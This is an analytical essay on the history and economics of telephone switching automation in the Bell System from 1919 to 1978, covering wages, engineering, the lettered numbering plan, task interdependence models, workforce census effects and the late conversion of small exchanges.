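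The immediate problem was that operators kept leaving. AT&T admitted in its annual report for 1919, as summarised in Bell Telephone News, that turnover had at one point reached a rate of 80,000 operators a year. The entire industry had only about 140,000 operators in 1920, so at that rate Bell was losing more than half of its operators a year. New operators were slow and made mistakes, and AT&T acknowledged that service had suffered.

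In the spring of 1920, according to the magazine's news from individual exchanges in Cleveland, the company was offering its operators a pay rise, a premium for regular attendance and a reward for bringing in recruits. Operators from Chicago had been sent to help, and one had just gone home after six months.

Price considers wages "probably the foremost factor", together with improvements in the machine. He says the pay of the women Bell wanted to hire rose steeply during and after the First World War, which made managers reconsider automatic switching. Orbach also blamed wages. He complained that other employers had been competing for the same workers, especially since the war, and that this had forced up both Bell's pay and the rates it needed to charge customers.

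AT&T's president, H. B. Thayer, justified the machines on similar grounds in the report for 1919. The machines cost more to buy than manual switchboards, but he expected lower operating expenses to "do much to offset the increasing cost" of service. He did not promise that service would become cheaper.

The postwar rise in pay cannot fully explain the Bell System's move to automatic switching, because the main steps came before it. The Newark trial began in 1913, the conference engineer spoke in 1916 and Gherardi made his recommendation in 1917. Wages were already rising during the war and may well have influenced Gherardi. But the company had been preparing for years, and without that work it would have had nothing suitable for a large city when labour became expensive.

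Feigenbaum and Gross compared about 3,000 cities to look for the effect of a tight labour market. They tested whether a city's characteristics in 1910, including the employment rate of young women, predicted whether it had a cutover before 1940 and how early it came. City size was a strong predictor, but the employment rate of young women was not. In the 2022 version of the paper, the results were similar when they used changes between 1910 and 1920 instead of 1910 levels.

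Feigenbaum and Gross also followed cities over time. Before a cutover, young women's overall employment was not changing unusually, but the share of them working as telephone operators was rising quickly, by about 20%. They conclude that Bell's own growing demand for operators drove automation, rather than a general shortage of workers.

This is evidence against the idea that Bell automated first wherever young women were scarce, but it is much weaker evidence against Price's explanation. An employment rate is only an indirect measure of how hard it was to hire, and it doesn't measure wages. More importantly, a comparison between cities cannot detect a change that affected all of them at once. If pay rose everywhere in 1918, the machine became more attractive everywhere. That could have influenced when Bell started, but Bell would still have begun with the largest cities because it saved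 the most there.

The two explanations also overlap, because a company that hires a growing share of a small group of workers pushes up their pay. Wages matter only relative to the cost of the machine. Wartime inflation also raised the cost of materials and factory labour, and Price gives no figures for how much faster operators' pay rose. His ranking of wages above the other causes is plausible, but his evidence does not establish it.

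### Engineering, cost and preference

Technical limits are enough to explain why Bell had no dial service in its large cities from 1889 to about 1905. The early machine could not have provided it, and Bell's own attempt in 1903 gave no better service than operators did. Management's preferences still played some part, because the company did little research on automatic switching until about 1900. A more interested management might have had a good machine some years sooner, though it is impossible to say how many.

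It is harder to say how much of the delay from 1905 to 1917 was technical. In cities with many exchanges, Bell had a technical problem that its engineers worked on steadily from 1907. In smaller cities the independents' equipment already worked, so the obstacle there was not technical.

The most likely obstacle was cost. Feigenbaum and Gross find that automatic switching, even once it was ready, was profitable for Bell only in larger markets. In 1917 Gherardi recommended it for large cities with several exchanges, where the engineering was hardest. Bell's plan therefore started with the big cities, which were the centre of its strategy. A company guided mainly by its belief in personal service would have kept operators there longest and experimented elsewhere. The managers' attachment to operators probably made them demand stronger evidence of savings, but they agreed to change once the engineers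 could provide it.

The last two years were ordinary preparation, since the regional companies usually needed two or three years to convert an exchange.

By this estimate, engineering alone explains about sixteen of the thirty years, and it also explains a good part of the next twelve. Cost explains most of the rest, and preference perhaps a few years in all. Engineering and cost are hard to separate because Bell's engineers were trying throughout to build a machine that was both good enough and cheap enough. The estimate for preference is the least certain. It would be higher if Bell could have run step-by-step exchanges profitably in medium-sized cities from about 1910, as some independents apparently did, but no one has published the cost figures needed to tell.

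## Why did automating one task mean changing the whole company?

Engineering, cost and managers' preferences explain much of Bell's delay, but Feigenbaum and Gross also point to how the company had organised its business. By the time a good switching machine existed, Bell had spent decades designing its telephones, directories, bills and prices around operators connecting every call, so replacing the operators meant changing all of these too.

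Tasks are interdependent when a change in how a company does one alters the cost or value of the others. Many tasks are nearly independent. For example, a household that bought a washing machine could leave its other chores as they were. But switching was linked to almost everything a telephone company did. Feigenbaum and Gross mapped Bell's business in fifteen parts, from payphones to regulators, and switching has more connections than any other part. They call a task "integral" if it is involved in every other activity of a firm, and they treat switching as very close to integral.

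### What a conversion involved

Bell had been moving telephones from operators to dial service for almost ten years when A. E. Van Hagan described a typical cutover in AT&T's *Bell Telephone Quarterly* (1929). At the end of 1928, more than 3.1 million Bell telephones, or 21.7%, had dial service, and over two million of those had switched from operator service.

Work on the new exchange took a year or two. In Van Hagan's example, the company built it a few blocks from the old one and ordered enough equipment for two years' growth. Crews laid underground cable and connected every customer's line to the new exchange while the old one kept handling calls.

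Every customer needed a new telephone, because the old ones had no dial. Workers then tested whether the machine could receive dialled numbers over each line, and repaired the lines that failed. Hotels and businesses needed new private switchboards that would work with the machine. The new switchboards often changed how these customers arranged for calls to be answered at night, which changed their entries in the directory.

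The telephone directory had to change because many customers got new numbers. Engineers spread the lines over the new equipment according to how many calls each customer made and received. Bell delivered the new directory in advance and asked customers to keep using the old one until midnight on the day of the cutover.

The public also had to learn to dial. To teach them, the companies used newspaper and radio announcements, cinema previews and demonstrations. In many places they also sent someone to every customer's premises, and had the customer dial some practice calls before the visit ended. Some customers resented having to dial their own calls, and Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some businesses may have hired secretaries to place and take calls.

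Bell needed new ways to handle emergencies and enquiries, because callers no longer reached an operator just by lifting the receiver. It had to build a smaller switchboard for the operators whom callers could still dial, and train those operators for several weeks in their new duties. It also had to find other ways to monitor calls and record the ones it charged for individually. The technicians who would maintain the machines trained for several months.

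Automation also changed Bell's finances. Operators' wages were the main cost that rose and fell with the number of calls, and most other costs were fixed. A machine cost a great deal at the start and much less per call afterwards, so converting an exchange altered the company's cash flow and return on capital. Regulators had approved Bell's prices on the basis of the old costs, and Bell needed their approval to change those prices.

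Western Electric also had to learn to make the new equipment in quantity. AT&T's engineers had to write instructions for choosing and installing it, and persuade managers in the regional companies who doubted that it would be reliable or save money.

Many of these jobs had to finish together. On the Saturday of a cutover, technicians moved the trunk lines to the new exchange in batches as traffic fell, with about 90% moved by eleven at night. Just before midnight, workers at the old exchange took about thirty seconds to pull out the small protective coils that connected customers' lines to the switchboard, and others cut the cables with axes. In the new building, a third group pulled out the strings of wedges that had kept the machinery from responding to calls, and customers could then dial.

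AT&T published this account in its own magazine, and Van Hagan clearly enjoyed the drama, but it is good evidence of how much work a conversion involved. It is weaker evidence that the work caused a delay of decades. Most of the work was laborious but familiar, and the crews did much of it in parallel. That work explains the two or three years that a regional company needed to convert an exchange. Interdependence can explain why Bell waited until 1919 only if it included problems that nobody yet knew how to solve.

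### The numbering problem

The best example is the telephone number. In the earliest exchanges, callers asked for people by name. According to Invention & Technology's *Your Evolving Phone Number* (1991), numbers began in Lowell, Massachusetts, during a measles outbreak in 1879, when a doctor worried that substitutes for the town's four operators would not know which line belonged to whom.

Once a city had several exchanges, callers gave the name of the exchange and then a number, such as "Rector 1987". Most exchanges took their names from streets or districts, and Bell tested new names by ear to make sure that operators would understand them. *Numbering system for automatic telephone exchanges* (1922), a patent that William Blauvelt of AT&T applied for in September 1918, explains why callers didn't use numbers alone. A city with more than 10,000 lines would need numbers of five digits or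 more, and the industry expected callers and operators to forget these or get them wrong more often than a name and up to four digits.

A dial could send digits but not the name of an exchange. Engineers had already proposed putting a letter beside each digit and giving every exchange a code of arbitrary letters. Blauvelt objected that these codes would be hard to remember and hard to pronounce clearly. Callers on manual exchanges would therefore still have to ask for an exchange by name, and the directory would have to print two numbers for every customer.

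He solved this by taking the code from the exchange's name. The directory would print the name's first letters in capitals, as in RECtor 1987. Callers with dials would dial R, E, C, 1, 9, 8 and 7, while those without would ask the operator for "Rector 1987", as before. The same entry worked for both, which mattered because large cities would have manual and dial exchanges side by side for years.

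The dial in the patent drawing has one letter in each hole, so REC is dialed as 742. On the dial that Bell adopted, most holes had three letters, from ABC on 2 to WXY on 9, and REC is 732. Q was missing, and Z shared a hole with zero until Bell dropped the Z. The 1 had no letters because lifting the receiver or knocking the dial could accidentally send a single pulse, which the exchange had to ignore. Invention & Technology dates the groups of three letters to 1917. The familiar layout may be slightly later, since in 1918 Blauvelt was still showing one letter per hole, with two as a possible extension.

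Eight holes on the dial carried letters, so three letters gave 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible codes. At up to 10,000 lines for each exchange, that was enough for about five million lines, far more than any city had. But some codes matched no usable name, and different names could have the same code. Blauvelt's sample directory page includes both Rector and Seaford. On the dial that Bell adopted, REC and SEA are both 732, so a city could not have used both names, and naming exchanges had become part of designing the switching system.

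The number of letters people dialled depended on the size of the city. Chicago used three letters and four digits, Cleveland two and four, and Dallas one and four. In small towns people dialled only three or four digits.

Feigenbaum and Gross consider this invention one of the most important that accompanied the machine, and think dial service might not have been possible without it. They may well be right about large American cities around 1920. Blauvelt wrote that the numbering difficulty had made fully automatic service impractical in very large communities, though he was applying for a patent and had every reason to make the problem sound serious.

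People could evidently manage long numbers once they were used to them, so the claim that they couldn't is too strong in general. Most countries never put letters on their dials. Bell announced in 1961 that it would phase out exchange names, and by 1978 even the last cities to change, Philadelphia and Seattle, had seven-digit numbers without names. But in about 1918, Bell needed a way to change machines without also making millions of customers change their habits, and it had to keep service working in half-converted cities.

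The date fits the theory of interdependence reasonably well. Blauvelt worked out the scheme at about the time Bell's engineers first recommended the machine for cities with several exchanges, the only places that needed the scheme. But Bell's interest in automating those cities may have led to the scheme, rather than the other way around. The idea is simple, and Bell had a strong reason to look for such a scheme once it was ready to buy machines for large cities.

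### A model of the integral task

Feigenbaum and Gross also express the argument mathematically. In their model, a company without competitors sells one product. Each unit requires n activities, such as billing and directory service in a telephone company. Every activity involves its own task and the integral task, switching. The company can do each task by hand or by machine.

For each unit sold, activity i costs

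g(i) = 1 − ½α(γ0 + γi) − β

if the company uses the same technology for switching and for the activity's own task. If it does one by hand and the other by machine, the cost is the same without the β. The symbols mean:

- γ0 is 1 if the company has automated switching and 0 if it has not.
- γi is 1 if the company has automated activity i's own task and 0 if it has not.
- α is the saving in an activity when machines do both of its tasks, so each machine saves ½α.
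- β is the further saving when the two tasks match, whether both are manual or both automatic.

α and β together must be less than 1, so that costs stay above zero. The cost of a unit, c, is n times the sum of all the g(i). The sum alone would be the obvious choice, but Feigenbaum and Gross multiply it by n to represent the extra trouble of coordinating more activities. Automating a task costs a fixed sum, θ, however much the company sells.

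At a price of P, customers buy M − aP units, where M is the size of the market and a is the number of sales lost when the price rises by 1. If each unit costs c to make, the company's profit before the cost of the machines is (P − c)(M − aP). Raising the price slightly earns more on each unit still sold but loses the margin, P − c, on each sale lost. Profit is highest where these two effects cancel out, at P = (M + ac) / 2a, which gives an operating profit of (M − ac)² / 4a.

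Suppose n = 2, α = 0.2, β = 0.15 and a = 1, and each task costs θ = 0.5 to automate. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Bell's accounts.

| | All manual | Only switching automated | Everything automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each activity | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65 |
| Cost of a unit, c | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Operating profit, large market (M = 10) | 10.89 | 10.24 | 13.69 |
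| Operating profit, small market (M = 5) | 0.64 | 0.49 | 1.44 |
| Cost of the machines | 0 | θ = 0.5 | 3θ = 1.5 |
| Profit after machines, large market | 10.89 | 9.74 | 12.19 |
| Profit after machines, small market | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

Automating only switching makes the product more expensive, because the machine saves 0.10 on each activity but the company loses the 0.15 it had saved by doing everything by hand. Whenever β is more than ½α, automating switching alone does not pay, even if the machine is free.

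Automating everything raises operating profit by 2.80 in the large market and by 0.80 in the small one. If it costs 1.5, the company in the large market should do it and the company in the small market should stay manual. Automating switching and one of the two activities lowers the unit cost to 3.1, but partial automation isn't the best choice in either market. A company that automated one step at a time would see its unit cost rise from 3.4 to 3.6, then fall to 3.1 and 2.6, so it would give up if it judged the project by the first step.

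As machines get cheaper, the large market converts once θ falls below 0.93 (2.80 / 3), and the small one only when θ falls below 0.27 (0.80 / 3).

The model explains very well why a company would change everything at once. It is less clear that it explains delay. Feigenbaum and Gross prove that a higher β makes full automation more profitable, because a fully automated company enjoys the benefit of matching too, and its lower costs let it sell more units. What interdependence removes is the cheaper option of automating switching by itself. Whether this delays the first machine depends on the numbers, as a comparison with a company for which matching has no value (β = 0) shows:

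| Highest θ at which the company automates anything | Without interdependence (β = 0) | With interdependence (β = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | 1.24 (switching only) | 0.93 (everything) |
| Small market | 0.24 (switching only) | 0.27 (everything) |

If machines get cheaper over time, interdependence delays automation in the large market but brings the first machine slightly sooner in the small one. So the model supports the claim that interdependence can cause delay, but not that it always does.

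The model's central quantity, β, the value of matching technologies, is also an assumption. Feigenbaum and Gross take it from earlier research on how the parts of a business fit together, and nobody has measured it for a telephone company. Some of Bell's changes, such as printing directories and teaching people to dial, adapted activities to the machine rather than automating them. θ makes more sense for these activities as the cost of adapting them.

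Bell's history also fits the model only loosely. Under a strict reading, the company would convert every activity or none, but operators kept handling long-distance calls and information for decades after local calls switched to dial. Local switching and long-distance work were evidently separate enough for Bell to automate one without the other.

### What happened to the workforce

If automating switching reorganised the business, the change should show up in the jobs people did. Feigenbaum and Gross looked for it in the censuses of 1910 to 1940, which recorded each person's occupation and industry. They combined these with their list of cutovers, for which they and their assistants had reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They left out cities that had more than 100,000 people in 1920, because those converted one neighbourhood at a time. This left 2,846 cities and towns, of which 261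 had a cutover before the 1940 census.

They compared the change in each converted town's telephone workforce with the change over the same period in towns that had not converted. For example, if the number of operators fell by 10% in a converted town and grew by 20% in the others, the converted town had a quarter fewer operators than it would have had without converting (0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75). The calculation allowed for different trends in each state and in towns of different sizes.

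The results are in natural logarithms, so a coefficient b means a proportional change of e^b − 1. For operators, e^(−0.443) is 0.642, so a cutover reduced their number by about 36%.

| Workers in the telephone industry | Coefficient | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Operators (women) | −0.443 | −36% |
| Clerks (women) | 0.100 | +11% |
| Bookkeepers (women) | 0.054 | +6% |
| Electricians (men) | −0.108 | −10% |
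| Electrical engineers (men) | 0.130 | +14% |
| Mechanics (men) | 0.069 | +7% |
| Linemen (men) | −0.040 | −4% |
| Managers | 0.088 | +9% |
| Inspectors | 0.053 | +5% |
| All workers | −0.262 | −23% |

The figure for linemen could easily be due to chance, and the one for bookkeepers is borderline significant. Feigenbaum and Gross describe the results as a fall of "nearly 50%" in operators and 30% in all workers, but the coefficients imply falls of 36% and 23%.

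Even these percentages are approximate. Many small towns had no telephone engineers or managers, and zero has no logarithm, so the calculation probably adds one to every count. If so, a town with eight operators would really have lost about 40% of them, and the 14% rise in engineers would be a fraction of one person in a typical town. Feigenbaum and Gross note that the increase in managers was small and started from a low base.

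They interpret the changes in the table as a reorganisation of the companies. Clerks took over some of the operators' remaining duties. Engineers replaced electricians because the companies now needed people who could set up a complicated electromechanical system as well as repair it. The remaining operators were about a year and a half older on average, which fits the more complicated work left to them. The number of workers per manager fell by about 13, compared with a sample average of 22, because a supervisor could watch a whole row of operators but not as many people doing different jobs.

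The findings for operators and managers are firmer than those for clerks and engineers. The usual statistical method can go wrong when towns convert at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross repeated the calculation with two newer methods that account for this. The number of operators fell by 37% with one method and 33% with the other, and the number of managers rose by about 10% with both. The number of clerks rose by 13% with one method and by a statistically insignificant 3% with the other. The number of engineers rose by 20% and 9%, though the smaller increase was only weakly significant.

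The telephone industry as a whole also shifted from electricians to engineers, on a much larger scale. Electricians fell from 3.0% of its workers in 1920 to 0.2% in 1940, while electrical engineers rose from 0.8% to 3.0%. Cutovers of the size measured in these towns could not have caused most of that change. Conversions in the big cities and new names for old jobs may each explain some of it.

### Does this show that interdependence caused the delay?

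In slides for a 2023 talk, Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledged that many of the changes in Bell's business are hard to measure systematically. They proposed treating the change in the workforce as a "sufficient statistic", a single measurement that can stand in for the others.

The census figures are weak evidence that links between switching and other work delayed automation. A company that replaces a third of its operators with machinery will need mechanics and will have fewer workers per manager, even if switching has no link to billing or directories. Clerks taking over operators' duties would be better evidence of interdependence, but that is the least stable of the main results. More importantly, the figures cover what happened when a town converted, so we can't use them to tell whether the need for those changes had held the conversion back.

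The company's records are better evidence on that point, because Bell's engineers were writing before they knew the outcome. Their doubts about letting customers dial unsupervised, their work on linking manual and dial exchanges, and Blauvelt's patent all concern how the machine would fit with the rest of the business.

But most independent telephone companies opening new exchanges did not choose dials, even though a new exchange had no manual business to adapt. Adapting an existing business therefore cannot have been the only obstacle.

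For Bell, interdependence is best understood as part of the engineering problem, not as a separate delay. It helps explain the twelve years before the 1917 recommendation, because a large city needed a machine that did more than connect calls. It explains less of the years before 1905, when the machine itself was poor.

Another objection is that the conversion was difficult because of the operator's job. Perhaps Bell could not easily automate switching because the "A" operator also had other duties, such as monitoring calls and writing tickets, that a machine could not do.

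Feigenbaum and Gross reply that the operators' duties were separable, since Bell gave the remaining ones to other workers when it installed the machines. The "B" operators are some evidence for this. These women did little except connect calls, so Bell had already separated much of the switching from the rest of the work in large cities. Feigenbaum and Gross think the important links were between switching and other parts of the business.

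Bell's trial in Newark suggests that automating one of the operator's tasks had limited value while people still did the others. Bell could automate the connections without disturbing customers, but it still had to pay operators to take the number for every call. The larger savings came only when customers dialed the numbers themselves, which required dials, lettered numbers, new directories and visits to people's homes.

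The reply also shows only that Bell eventually separated the duties, and gives little evidence of how hard that was. In the automatic exchanges of 1921, for example, operators still spent time on payphone coins and party-line billing.

The two explanations overlap. Monitoring and billing appear on Feigenbaum and Gross's map as separate activities linked to switching, but the "A" operator also did both by hand. The numbering plan and the private switchboards were outside her job, so they are the clearest cases of interdependence across the company. Billing and assistance were linked to the rest of the company through the operator.

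## Why were small exchanges automated last?

Bell automated its first exchange in 1919 and its last in 1978, and most of the late ones were small. Automating a small exchange saved little in wages, and the cost of conversion did not fall in proportion. Operators also cost more per customer in large cities than in small ones, so automation saved more per customer there.

### The cost of converting one exchange

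In an interview, *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023), the economist Michael Webb explains the delay by the fixed cost of automating each exchange. Replacing the many operators at a city exchange saved a lot of money, but a rural exchange might have had only one operator, and the new equipment was still expensive.

Dial service in Mendocino, a small town on the Californian coast, cost nearly $160,000, according to the Kelley House Museum. This covered land, a 19-by-22-foot building, the dial equipment, a new switchboard for long-distance and assistance calls, and a new telephone for every customer. The land, the building and part of the equipment would have cost nearly as much for half as many customers. The company also still needed somebody at the new switchboard, so it could not save all of its operators' wages.

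### Possible connections

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that city size also mattered because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of subscribers. Each of Q subscribers can call Q − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections. With 45,000 subscribers, that is more than a billion. If the cost of manual service depends on the number of possible connections, that cost grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and so does the saving from a machine that makes each connection cheaper.

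An exchange 50 times larger than another would then be about 2,500 times more valuable to automate. The table compares this with a saving that grows in proportion to the number of subscribers. The $100,000 figure is invented.

| | 10,000 subscribers | 200 subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Possible connections | 49,995,000 | 19,900 |
| Yearly saving, if it grows with subscribers | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Yearly saving, if it grows with connections | $100,000 | $40 |

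Because the number of connections grows with the square of an exchange's size, the time between the first conversions and the last is also longer. If every conversion has the same fixed cost, the machine must save four times as much per connection for an exchange half the size to be worth converting.

Feigenbaum and Gross add that machines improve more and more slowly. In their formula, the saving per connection at time t is a fraction 1 − e^(−t) of the most it can ever be. Take a large exchange that is worth converting once the machine reaches 10% of its potential:

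1. The large exchange converts when 1 − e^(−t) = 0.1, so t = 0.105.
2. An exchange half as large needs four times the saving, or 40% of the potential, so t = 0.511. It waits almost five times as long.
3. An exchange a third as large needs nine times the saving, or 90%, so t = 2.303. It waits about 22 times as long.
4. An exchange a quarter as large needs 160%, which is impossible. It converts only if the town grows or the equipment gets cheaper.

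The formula is an assumption, and Feigenbaum and Gross don't fit it to Bell's costs. But it shows how a modest difference in size could cause decades of delay, even if no one was slow or stubborn.

### The order in which cities changed

Larger cities got dial service earlier. Feigenbaum and Gross ranked the cities in their sample by their 1910 size. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of those ranked 51 to 100, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest.

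| First cutover | Number of cities | Average population aged 16 and over, 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1920 | 29 | 38,900 |
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 116,800 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 43,900 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,400 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,100 |
| None by April 1940 | 2,660 | 4,100 |

A few very large cities raise the average for the early 1920s, but it declines steadily afterwards. Independent companies served most of the 29 cities in the top row.

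Feigenbaum and Gross also compared cities within the same state to estimate the effect of size. The chance of a cutover by 1940 rose by 0.134 for every increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of the adult population. Doubling a population raises its logarithm by 0.693, so a city with twice the population was about 9 percentage points more likely to have had a cutover (0.134 × 0.693 = 0.093). (They report 12.5%, which does not follow from the coefficient.) This is a large effect, since 11% of the cities had a cutover by then. Among the cities that converted between 1920 and 1940, one with twice the population converted about 1.2 years earlier, and one with ten times the population about four years earlier.

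Size and state together explain only about a quarter of the differences between cities, so local circumstances could have mattered a lot. The method also slightly exaggerates the role of size, because it records a city's first cutover and a city with dozens of exchanges had more chances to have an early one.

Nearly all of Bell's cities with more than half a million people had begun switching to dial by 1925, but they converted one neighbourhood at a time, and many still had manual exchanges in 1940. By then, nearly every city of 50,000 to 100,000 people that had started was completely on dial. So Bell did not simply convert cities in order from largest to smallest.

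The sample leaves out places with 2,000 people or fewer in 1920 and ends in 1940, so it provides no direct evidence about the villages that converted last. Feigenbaum and Gross infer that the same economics applied to them, and note that 43.5% of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940.

### Does the cost really grow with the square?

The order of the conversions cannot settle this, because large cities would also have come first if a fixed cost were the only cause. The industry's own employment figures are a better test.

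Between 1917 and 1922, before dial service had spread far, the number of telephones in the United States rose by 22%, from 11.7 million to 14.3 million. If the work of connecting calls grew with the square of the number of telephones, it should have risen by about 50%. The number of women the telephone companies employed, most of them operators, rose by 21%. The companies employed 7.5% more women per million calls (8.42, up from 7.83), but about the same number per thousand telephones (14.5, down from 14.6).

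Between 1902 and 1917, the number of telephones grew fivefold, and the number of employees of both sexes per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0.

These are national totals, and much of the growth came from new exchanges in new places rather than from exchanges getting larger. The companies were also improving their switchboards, which would have hidden part of any rise in the cost of a large network. Even so, operators' work grew far more slowly than the square law predicts.

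Operators were paid to connect the calls people made, and people with more neighbours to call did not call all of them. In 1922 people made fewer than five calls a day from the average telephone. Joining two lines on the same switchboard took one operator and one pair of cords, whether the exchange had 500 lines or 5,000.

City calls were more expensive because many needed a second operator. If a city has k exchanges of equal size and people call each other at random, a fraction 1 − 1/k of the calls go to another exchange. With two exchanges that is half of them, and with ten it is 90%. At Erickson's peak rates, an "A" operator spent about 14 seconds on each call and a "B" operator about four. By this estimate, the second operator added at most a little over a quarter to the labour of an average call, and most of that increase came with the first few exchanges. The true increase was larger,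 because "A" operators worked more slowly when they had to pass a call on, and some calls also needed a tandem operator. Even so, it was nowhere near proportional to the size of the city.

A fixed cost per exchange cannot be the whole explanation either. A 10,000-line exchange that was the only one in its city needed no more machinery than one of the same size in New York, and probably less. If only the fixed cost had mattered, Bell would have wanted to convert both. Yet in 1917 Gherardi recommended machines for cities with several exchanges and operators for cities with one. The reason must have been the extra work of connecting exchanges to each other and the difficulty of hiring enough operators to do it.

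Feigenbaum and Gross are right that manual service became harder as a city grew, but their formula greatly overstates by how much. Their explanation of the long tail still holds, because a fixed cost and a moderate rise in the cost of each call are enough to make small towns the last to automate. The difference between large and small towns is just less extreme than 2,500 to one.

### Why did the first automatic exchanges serve small places?

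Independent companies installed Strowger's machine in small towns while Bell was still using operators in its cities. Price calls this an upside-down story of technology adoption. Zhu Wang, an economist at the Richmond Fed, told him that large firms usually adopt new production technology first, because they can spread its fixed cost over more output.

Mueller's explanation is that the early machines also became more expensive per customer as the network grew. Bell Laboratories Record (1953), the magazine of Bell's research laboratories, describes the earliest automatic exchanges, in which each customer had a separate switch and every switch had a terminal for every line. An exchange with 100 lines needed 100 × 100 = 10,000 terminals, and one with 10,000 lines would have needed 100 million. The design was practical for one or two hundred lines at most. The number of terminals grew with the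 square of the number of lines, so the square law held for the machines rather than the operators.

Engineers solved the problem by making calls share equipment. Hill (1953) describes how the Strowger company did this in *The Early Years of the Strowger System*. La Porte had about 75 subscribers in 1892 and used the original design. In 1893 the company's engineers began work on a chain of selectors and connectors, in which no switch had to reach every line. They installed this system at Augusta, Georgia, in 1897 for about 400 lines, but each selector had only one path to each group of connectors, and the system was too inefficient to sell. They then designed selectors that searched for a free path automatically. The first exchange with a practical version opened in New Bedford, Massachusetts, in November 1900, with equipment for 3,600 lines.

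From then on, an exchange ten times larger needed one more selector in the chain for each call, a far smaller burden than ten times as many terminals on every switch. Mueller's explanation is right for the machines of the 1890s but much weaker for those of the 1900s.

The independents also served large cities. According to Hill, Strowger exchanges opened in the centre of Chicago in February 1903 with about 1,500 subscribers, in Dayton that July with 1,300, and in Grand Rapids in January 1904 with 5,300, where the new exchange replaced a manual switchboard. Los Angeles followed in July 1904 with branch exchanges that worked alongside a manual one. The average city that converted before 1920 had nearly ten times as many adults as the average city that still had no dial service in 1940. "Small first" is a fair description of the 1890s and of the companies, many of which were small, but it is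 less accurate for the places they served.

In the smallest exchanges, automation was attractive because it could cover the night shift. At the average rate of use in 1922, a hundred telephones produced about 470 calls a day, or about two hours' work for an operator who could connect 230 an hour. To offer service around the clock, the company had to pay somebody for all 24 hours. Manual service therefore cost more per customer in villages and large cities than in the towns between them, where one exchange could keep its operators busy.

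A single small exchange also avoided the numbering problem and the links to manual exchanges that made large cities so difficult.

According to Bell Laboratories Record, Bell also tried small automatic exchanges, starting with 50 lines in Queens, New York, in 1902. They were meant for communities too small to occupy one operator full time. The engineers found that an unattended exchange had to meet extra requirements that they could not yet satisfy, and Bell went back to manual service. EBSCO adds that Bell's small automatic systems needed constant maintenance, cost more than manual ones, and did not eliminate operators entirely.

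The weakness of the argument about night shifts is that replacing an operator in a small exchange saved one modest wage, but the company then had to pay for the equipment and for a technician to maintain it. In a big exchange, a few technicians could maintain machinery that replaced a hundred or more operators.

Wang's rule holds better for exchanges than for companies. Automatic Electric, the successor to Strowger's company, spread the cost of developing the machine over many buyers, so an independent did not have to be large to own one. But it needed an exchange where the machine would save enough to cover its price, and most independents with small exchanges evidently concluded that it would not save enough in theirs.

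### Machines for small towns

Small exchanges became worth converting when manufacturers offered equipment that suited them. According to Telephone Tribute, Bell developed smaller systems as the conversion went on. Bell designed the 350-A to run unattended, while operators in a distant town handled long-distance calls and assistance. The 360-A had faults, and Bell replaced it with the 355-A, which it used widely in small communities.

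Bell installed the first 356A, a dial exchange for 75 lines, at Roberts, Idaho, in February 1951, according to Telephone World's *Telephone Switch Timeline*. The first automatic exchange, at La Porte, had opened with about the same number of subscribers nearly sixty years earlier, in 1892.

Dial equipment was available to most small towns long before the last of them adopted it. Among small places in Maine, Sabattus and Wales changed to dial in 1939, followed by Norway, Oxford, Mechanic Falls and Gorham in 1940 and Pownal in 1948, according to the Sun Journal, a newspaper in the state. Bryant Pond, 17 miles from Norway, kept its operators until 1983.

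The way the Hathaways ran the Bryant Pond exchange explains much of the difference. Richmond (1972) visited when it had about 300 subscribers. Nobody sat at the switchboard between 11:30 at night and 5 in the morning, and an alarm in the bedroom woke the owners if anyone called. Elden Hathaway worked on the railway during the day and did his telephone work at nights and weekends. The Hathaways' daughters could operate the board, and two neighbours worked part time.

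A machine could have saved the Hathaways very little money because they already provided night service for almost nothing. Companies that paid night staff had a stronger reason to automate. According to a later note to Richmond's article, the couple sold the business in 1981 because labour and materials were getting more expensive and many newer residents wanted private lines.

### The Depression and the war

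The slowdown in the 1930s and the halt during the war account for only a small part of the 59 years. Dial telephones rose from 21.7% of Bell's total at the end of 1928 to 32% in 1930, or about five percentage points a year. During the 1930s the rate fell to 2.8 points a year. At the earlier pace Bell would have reached its 1940 share of 60% around 1936, so the Depression delayed it by about four years.

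The drop in demand was probably part of the cause. The country had 18.5 million telephones in 1927 and 17.4 million in 1932. With fewer customers, Bell had less reason to add capacity.

Wartime limits on copper delayed automation by up to four more years. Together, the two interruptions explain roughly eight years of the delay, perhaps fewer if Bell caught up on postponed work afterwards, but not the remaining fifty or so.

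The count of cities supports the same conclusion. If cutovers had continued through the 1930s at the pace of the late 1920s, about 100 of the 2,660 cities that lacked dial service in 1940 would have had it by then.

### The last exchanges

In the 1970s Bell made a film about its few remaining manual exchanges (AT&T Archives, 2012). One, in Virginia City, Nevada, had a single operator, who had worked there since 1949. St. Ignace, a summer resort in Michigan, still had switchboards from the 1940s. Santa Catalina Island was the last to convert.

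Size does not fully explain why Catalina came after the other two. It had about 2,000 people, while Virginia City had only about 850 as late as 2010. Mental Floss' *The Last Towns to Get Dial Telephones* suggests that remoteness could also make it uneconomic to replace a working switchboard. Bell would have had to ship equipment and technicians to the island. Nobody has published the company's own calculation, so the order in which the last few exchanges were converted may have depended as much on the age of a switchboard or a regional company's timetable as on cost.

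By then, new electronic switches also provided call waiting and other services that customers on manual exchanges could not have. Converting the last exchanges saved little on operators' wages, but it let the company sell these services.

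## Did monopoly, regulation or opposition from workers slow the change?

Small exchanges were converted last because converting them saved little, but a company under more pressure might have done it sooner. Bell had few rivals for most of the dial era, regulators controlled its prices, and for a time many of its operators belonged to unions. The evidence that monopoly slowed the change is weak. Regulation and the unions, if they had any effect, probably sped it up.

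### Monopoly

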